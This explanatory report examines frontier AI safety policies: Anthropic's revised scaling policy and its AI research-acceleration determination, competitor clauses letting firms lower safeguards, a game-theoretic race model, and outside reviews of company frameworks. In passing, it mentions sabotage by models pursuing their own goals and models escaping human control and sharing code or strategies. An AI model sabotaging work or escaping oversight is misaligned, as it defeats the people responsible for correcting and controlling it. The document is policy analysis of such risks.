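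Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing harmful goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models this capable. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic abolished this lower threshold just as it was becoming difficult to say that its models were below it, although the sabotage report covered some of the same ground.

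The remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had already been using this measure for AI R&D-5. Version 3.1 clarified that it referred to progress in what models can do, not to researchers' productivity. In an example from Version 3.4, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one would require growth of about 81 times (9 × 9), and a company could double its researchers' output without coming near that figure.

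Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic does not count a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays level, reasoning that the gains from AI may only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. This exclusion fits a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that models could do a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering the threshold.

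By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was close to the threshold. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

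On 5 November METR published the results of a separate 11-week investigation. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval is too wide to show whether the rate had doubled. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nevertheless thought the threshold had already been crossed.

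Anthropic's position changed over two weeks of filings with the American securities regulator. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed in an amendment that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The same amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 for its shares, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports.

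The determination rested on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had written in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling. Benchmark scores rise only after the underlying research is finished, so waiting for proof could make the determination too late to be useful. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts. Zinner found no mention of which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and no announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had written on 5 November that a report on Anthropic's standing against the policy would follow within weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic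 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended keeping the causes of the speed-up secret, partly because disclosing them would help other developers go faster.

### What the finding triggered

Meeting the threshold called for the measures on Anthropic's own list but did not require a pause. These measures included ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one independent outsider. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats or suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It had already launched the security research by April. The stronger safeguards remained recommendations for the industry. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the finding.

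Version 3.4 promises a delay in two situations involving a model past the threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is about to can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither situation looks likely soon. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the second is ruled out if even one of those competitors can't show that the risk is contained.

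Under version 2.2, the finding would have had much larger consequences. Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood AI R&D-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Without that protection, Anthropic would have had to pause, invoke the competitor clause or argue that it had not crossed the threshold. The old policy might not have applied on the same day, because the threshold's definition has changed since version 2.2 and the November finding relied on forecasts. Still, the company made its declaration less than nine months after ending the pause commitment.

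This sequence supports the point about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on forecasts, while it still thought its newest released model was below it. It is hard to imagine a company doing this if the declaration required it to stop work. The new policy probably did make Anthropic more candid, as Karnofsky had hoped, but it did so by greatly reducing the consequences of declaring a threshold met.

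### "Not a safe AI company"

A short statement against Anthropic, titled "MisAnthropic", appeared on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* confirms that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was responsible for it. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers also accused Anthropic of using its reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while it retreated from earlier commitments, including the pause.

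At least 80 people had signed the statement when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the company had not immediately responded to its request for comment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, and a co-founder of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk started. The statement is hard to dismiss as the work of one faction because its signatories hold such different views, but those who want faster development are unlikely to have signed because they wanted Anthropic to pause. Exame also points out that the statement is a charge about the company's conduct and contains no technical test of its models.

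Much of the charge fits the definition of safety washing. The public believed Anthropic was bound to pause, and the company weakened and then removed that commitment. Anthropic also benefited from its reputation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a 30 November essay in which Amodei wrote that many of the company's recruits had joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought version 3.0 simply dropped a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself.

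The charge is weaker for the period since February 2026. Anthropic announced version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and stated in writing that it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The current policy contains no promise to pause. Anthropic has also accepted adverse consequences for its restrictions elsewhere, including a legal fight with the White House over military use of its models. But the old promise had contributed a good deal to its reputation, and the company was still benefiting from that reputation when it raised $81 billion from investors.

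### The six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, or how well their behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

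Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. After training any model that advanced the state of the art, it would also wait 14 days before using the model for research to make later models more capable. The wait did not apply to safety and security research.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's filing of 26 October disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. The delay was therefore not a response to the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the November threshold finding probably did not cause it either. The post also notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November as usual. It still accepts that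 some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic had argued in February that a developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe. By the autumn it was willing to slow down alone, at least for a while. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are a few months apart and Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind. A company with a lead of that size can delay for several weeks and stay ahead, but it might lose its lead if it paused for a year. The collective-action argument is therefore much stronger against the open-ended pause in the old policy than against a short one. Anthropic could have replaced its old promise with a smaller one, such as a fixed delay whenever it meets the AI research threshold. Williams and Freund had also argued in March that the company could make more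 unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Karnofsky's supporters can reasonably point out that Anthropic slowed down without a rule requiring it to. But the company can also shorten the delay without breaking a rule, and it alone will judge in January whether its safeguards are good enough. Amodei thinks such voluntary steps are insufficient and wants legal limits, because one developer that does not follow safety standards could put the public at risk even if most do.

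## Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards when a rival does

A competitor clause lets an AI developer lower its safeguards if a rival has a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI adopted one in 2025, and Anthropic had one until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Both companies argued that strict safeguards on their own models do little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This argument can hold for deliberate misuse, since an attacker needs only one poorly protected model, but it is much less likely to hold for accidents, which become more common as more people use such models.

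### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a successful biological attack is 10 in a million a year without a certain AI model and 15 in a million with it. The absolute risk is 15 in a million, and the marginal risk, the amount the model adds, is 5 in a million. The marginal risk depends on the baseline, which here is a world without the model.

In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It is easier to estimate than absolute risk because catastrophes are rare and little evidence shows how likely they are. A developer might compare its model with what people can do unaided, the tools available in some past year, or its own previous model. The brief is about a more unusual comparison, with the model a competitor is offering now.

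Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to set a minimum standard of safety. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as those already running. Under a competitor clause, by contrast, a dangerous product on the market becomes a reason to accept another. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The closest parallel they found was research on viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work on the same virus, but those laboratories are under strict outside oversight.

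### What the six companies wrote

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compared risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | Date of wording | Key words | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Could lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
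| OpenAI | April 2025 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Can lower safeguards, on several conditions, if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Can reduce protection against theft if a model lacks these and the other models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe depends on it |
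| Microsoft | February 2025 | "the marginal capability uplift a model may provide" | Compares a model with available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Counts only the help a model adds to what is already available |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a decision to lower a safeguard, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon put the comparison with other models into their definitions of danger, which may have a larger effect. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither is essential to it, so on a literal reading of Meta's definition neither is critical. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition. Under wording like this, a threshold also becomes harder to reach whenever another developer releases a better model, and the company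 never has to announce that it has lowered a safeguard.

Anthropic's first clause, in 2023, was much narrower than the one in the table. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024 and promised that, if it used it, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund note that the clause was in a footnote, which may help explain why outsiders took the commitment to pause at face value. OpenAI gave its clause its own headed section and mentioned it when announcing the framework.

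Some of this wording has since changed. Under its current policy, Anthropic may still cite rivals' models to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then publish a report on how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how far the comparison influenced the decision, and what it did to press for regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve the report. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

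OpenAI's clause appears to remain in force, as the company said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, measures the help a model gives novices with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that rivals cannot change.

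In September 2025, Google DeepMind had already removed a broader statement that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on what other developers did. The company's wording in the table may be out of date, because Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced that version in April. Meta's may be too, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by July.

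### Three judgements a company has to make

A company must establish that a rival's model has the dangerous ability before using a competitor clause. Developers find this difficult even with their own models. Anthropic was still working out whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold when it released the model under stronger safeguards. The company later argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim. A company knows far less about a rival's model. It can test the public version or read the rival's results, but developers use different tests and may exaggerate what their models can do. Cooperation would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together on testing.

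The company must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which is difficult because developers keep some safeguards secret and others can't be seen from outside. Someone testing a chatbot can see that it answers a dangerous question, but not whether the developer has flagged the account. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

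Even a company that gets both of these right has to work out how lowering its own safeguards would affect the total risk. OpenAI's clause forbids any change that would "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and Anthropic assumed in its clause that its own contribution would be "small", but neither company gave a figure.

Mistakes about a rival's model are likely to favour lower safeguards. A company that wants to save money or release a model sooner has a reason to believe that its rival's model is very capable and badly protected, because both beliefs help it meet the conditions for lowering its own safeguards.

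### When matching a rival adds to the total

The effect on total risk depends partly on how many people use each model. Suppose a company with 100 million users causes 1 serious harm per million users, and a rival with 10 million users causes 3 per million. The company causes 100 harms and the rival 30, for a total of 130. If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it causes 300 harms and the total rises to 330. The total rises this much because most people were using the company's model, even though one with weaker safeguards was already available.

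Williams and colleagues expect bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and worsened delusions to follow this pattern. The safety frameworks cover catastrophes, so these harms fall largely outside them and a competitor clause would not usually apply. Loss of control is a better test because the frameworks cover it. If each badly guarded model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues suggest that the danger could grow if escaped models exchanged code or strategies.

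Misuse can be different, because an attacker can already choose the weaker model. Suppose ten would-be attackers each have a 3% chance of success with the rival's model and a 1% chance with the company's. If all ten already use the rival's, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.3 whether or not the company lowers its safeguards. But if five use the company's model because it is better known, the expected number is 0.2, and the company raises it to 0.3 by lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. The company's argument therefore works only if attackers know about the weaker model and can easily switch to it. They must also gain nothing from using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because models have different strengths.

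The argument is strongest for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a closely guarded model if anybody can download one with the same abilities. Google DeepMind's wording relies on this reasoning, but it requires only that the other model be publicly available with weaker security, not that it be downloadable. If people can use the other model only through a company's website, a thief still has a reason to steal one, because a stolen copy would not have the company's filters.

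### Small increases that add up

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in June 2025 were the same six companies, warned in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that judging each model by its marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases combine into a large one. If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 10% and call the change small, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Each company after the first compares itself with a market that earlier companies have already made more dangerous. A limit of 25% above a fixed baseline would have ruled out the third increase, which would have brought the total to 33% above the starting point.

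The decline could also be sudden, because one developer that ignores the usual precautions could give every company with a competitor clause grounds to lower its safeguards at the same time.

The Frontier Model Forum also raised objections to fixed baselines. Such baselines could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and companies might not be able to keep to them without industry-wide standards. The world also becomes more or less dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum left the question open, but suggested that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current level and share enough information to allow the comparison. This would help only if somebody fixed the current level at a particular date, because otherwise the standard would fall along with the industry's safeguards.

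### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to show how competition might lead developers to take risks that none of them would take alone. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

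A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the benefit of the cut is proportional to *se*/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and this drawback is proportional to 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the drawback, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

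Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when it knows every team's. The table shows the results of their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
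| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes teams less careful, and having more teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk was always lowest when no team knew its own position or its rivals'. A team that does not know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, but a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

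They suggest that real teams might reach the dangerous outcome gradually, with each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. A competitor clause lets companies do something similar. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival whose conduct it cites, so if every developer kept the same promise, two of them could not take turns undercutting each other. But OpenAI's rule would still let several careful companies drop to just above the least careful one. Anthropic's old clause, as Williams and colleagues quote it, contained no such limit, although the Frontier Model Forum credited Anthropic with a promise to keep "more conservative safeguards" than the other developer.

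### What the model leaves out

The model has one race, one winner and no regulator. Teams cannot make binding agreements, and safety always slows a team down, whereas a real company may win customers or recruits by being careful. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, several companies sell similar AI systems at once and the risks add up, which is the situation competitor clauses address. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. The percentages in the table therefore show which way the risk moves and are not forecasts.

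Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams decide in every round whether to follow safety precautions, and a disaster wipes out the gains of teams that skipped them. Restraint might be easier to sustain in such a race, since careful teams do not always suffer from the recklessness of others.

A newer result complicates the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is holding back. The two findings are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close can tempt a company to hurry, but companies that have agreed to slow down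 need a way to check on each other. A company also needs information about its rivals to tell whether a competitor clause allows it to lower its safeguards.

### The case for the clauses, and whether anyone has used one

The best argument for a competitor clause is that safeguards take money and time that a company could use better elsewhere. If a freely available model already gives attackers everything they need, blocking the same requests elsewhere mostly inconveniences legitimate users. Many companies find the argument more persuasive because of rivalry between countries, since domestic rules may not apply to a foreign developer. Anthropic also pointed to its rivals when it turned some of its commitments into industry-wide recommendations.

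OpenAI's clause has more protections than the others. The company must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and share information to show that they are. Early criticism of the clause, as Fortune (2025) reported, centred on a one-sentence summary that mentioned none of these conditions.

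The promise to announce any change is the most valuable of these conditions, because outsiders can hold OpenAI to it. Staying stricter than a rival is a weak limit by itself. In the example with 100 million users, a company that went from 1 harm per million users to 2.9 would still be stricter than its rival, but the total number of harms would rise from 130 to 320. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition has been met.

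In their review of Anthropic's 2026 policy, Williams and Freund thought keeping the old clause would have given the company an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Lowering safeguards under such a clause also carries a legal danger. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker who gets cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some places would hold all five liable. An AI company that had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard would also struggle to claim the harm was unforeseeable.

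No company is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues reported no case, and when OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the company's highest danger level, it strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic has deleted its clause. According to thezvi's blog post on the company's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic now gives both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given everyone else's, but a company can state its marginal risk without using it to justify a release.

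Rivals' safeguards may have had an influence despite the lack of announcements. Separately from its competitor clause, OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever the group decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The group looks at other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and at any public evidence of how well they are protected. A weakly guarded rival could make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate in an ordinary release decision, where OpenAI's promises to announce a change and stay stricter than the rival would not apply.

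## What outside reviewers found in company frameworks and tests

Outsiders can catch an unannounced change in a company's safeguards only if someone reads its documents closely and compares them over time. Two groups have done this for most of the leading AI companies. One scored the frameworks against practice in older industries, and the other asked a panel of experts for grades. Neither gave any company a high mark. The tests behind the frameworks are harder to judge, because the companies run most of them and decide who else may examine them.

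### A score for each promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Their criteria come from a scheme by Campos and colleagues, who adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the study, so it partly measures companies against its authors' own idea of good practice.

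The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it sets limits on them, how it reduces them, and who is in charge. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for a framework that did not mention it to 100% for one that met it as well as possible. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and a second scored the fourth, then two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company can dispute any score it disagrees with.

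The median was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups.

A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that much better frameworks are already feasible. The figure is somewhat optimistic, because taking the highest of 12 marks on each of 65 criteria also picks up any marks that were too generous, and provisions written for different companies may not fit together. But each provision is already in at least one company's framework, which makes it harder for the other companies to call it impractical.

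The gap was widest on risk governance, where the best provisions combined would have scored 75% but the median score was 20%. Much of what was missing is ordinary corporate practice that requires no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Setting limits on risk is harder, and the best provisions combined would have scored only 39% in that area. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

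Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. A careless company with a detailed document can score higher than a careful one with a short document. The researchers also checked whether a threshold existed, but not whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

xAI shows how far paper and practice can diverge. It had committed itself to sharing test results, yet it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the report that normally contains them. The draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out.

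Rankings also depend on what the reviewer counts. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and the study discloses that SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Reviewers graded the areas they knew about, decided how much weight to give each indicator, and could add written comments. The institute then averaged the grades.

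The table shows the results next to the earlier scores for the five companies that both groups reviewed and that had published a framework. Several of those frameworks changed between the two reviews.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk governance score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
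| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |

Of the other four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, got a D-, while China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. One passage in the full report gives OpenAI a C+, but the Future of Life Institute's summary lists it as a C, and its average of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

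The panel's criticisms of the frameworks were much the same as SaferAI's. Few thresholds came with numbers, and few companies gave anyone independent the power to check or stop a decision. The panel did its own grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on its evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for these criticisms than two fully separate assessments would be.

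The institute is also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. The grading partly reflects its politics. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Both count toward the information-sharing grade, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI a B-, so they cannot explain the lower grades in other areas.

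Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its business customers decide how to adapt a model and can build in their own controls, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Mistral also told the AFP news agency that the index did not suit its approach.

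The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a developer prevents people from removing safeguards through further training, which a company can hardly do if it releases its models openly. But openness does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit, and Meta published one in 2025 while still planning to release its models openly. Mistral also did badly on standard safety tests, which anyone can run on an open or a closed model.

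### Did Google DeepMind and Meta weaken their promises to pause?

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if a model approached a risk threshold. Anthropic dropped its promise openly. OpenAI kept a commitment to halt, but it can end a halt by writing its own standard. The changes at Google DeepMind and Meta attracted less attention, and the two companies' own documents support the finding to varying degrees.

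Meta (2025) put its highest risk level under the heading "Stop development". The company said it would pause work on a model that appeared to make a catastrophic attack possible, limit access to a few experts, and resume only when it had found adequate safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced this text in April 2026, uses the heading "Develop with Mitigations" instead.

The rule is closer to the old one than its new heading suggests. Meta will continue developing such a model only if it has tested its safeguards and found that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If the safeguards are not ready, the work still has to stop. The weakness is in the summary table, which permits development when risks are "within acceptable levels" but does not define "acceptable".

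Meta also made its highest level easier to reach. Under the old version, a model qualified only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. Now a model qualifies if its continued development could substantially contribute to one. The framework now covers loss of human control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. To decide whether a danger is new, Meta now compares it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a danger can count as new even if a rival's model already poses it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "more rigorous", which is fair on these points. The reviewers were right that Meta had softened its language about stopping, but the obligation itself changed less than the heading suggests.

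The case against Google DeepMind is stronger. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The April 2026 version instead lists the conditions under which Google will consider a risk acceptable. If a model could help with an attack, this version requires safeguards against misuse before external release, but not before internal use or further development. Protection against theft must reach a recommended level unless Google judges it adequate for another reason, for example because it matches the security of similar models or because the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the risks.

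These rules do not specify what Google will do if a model fails to meet the conditions. A reader may infer that the company would hold the model back, since the risk would be unacceptable, but in 2024 Google DeepMind stated this outright. When Google decides whether its own safeguards are good enough for release, it may now also consider how weakly other companies protect similar models.

When Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025, it presented explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable as part of a more detailed account of its methods. An outside review of the April version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall because it added lower warning levels and better protection against theft. The review also criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework as still too dependent on the company's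 internal judgement.

### One danger, several definitions

Comparing one company's old and new promises is easier than comparing two companies. The table's definitions of severe harm come from evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected. Its thresholds also draw on *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

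| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks | Harm it counts as severe or catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels, defined by what the model can do | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind | One level, defined by the harm that the model's help would add | No figure |
| Anthropic | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy; two levels in a separate compliance document | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion (compliance document) |
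| Meta | Help with any of three kinds of attack or fraud | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| xAI | No numerical limit | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion |

An attack that killed 200 people would count under xAI's definition and Anthropic's compliance document but not under OpenAI's definition. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, which is true only of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's two documents define catastrophe differently, so even specialists can misunderstand what the company has promised.

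The larger difference is that OpenAI's threshold is based on ability and Google DeepMind's on harm. A model that automates attacks on well-defended targets could reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's threshold, if the attacks would add too little harm. Anterola and colleagues propose translating both into expected harm per year, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success.

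Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. A model that raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2% increases the expected annual harm from $100 million to $300 million, adding $200 million. That figure assumes the public can use the model through the company's website. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. For a model with the same abilities, the added harm is $20 million with a factor of 0.1 for a small group of approved users, and $400 million with a factor of 2 for a version that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

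The success rate of a whole attack can also rise faster than test scores do. An attack often has several stages, and all of them must work. If each of five stages has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each stage has a 90% chance, the attack succeeds about 59% of the time.

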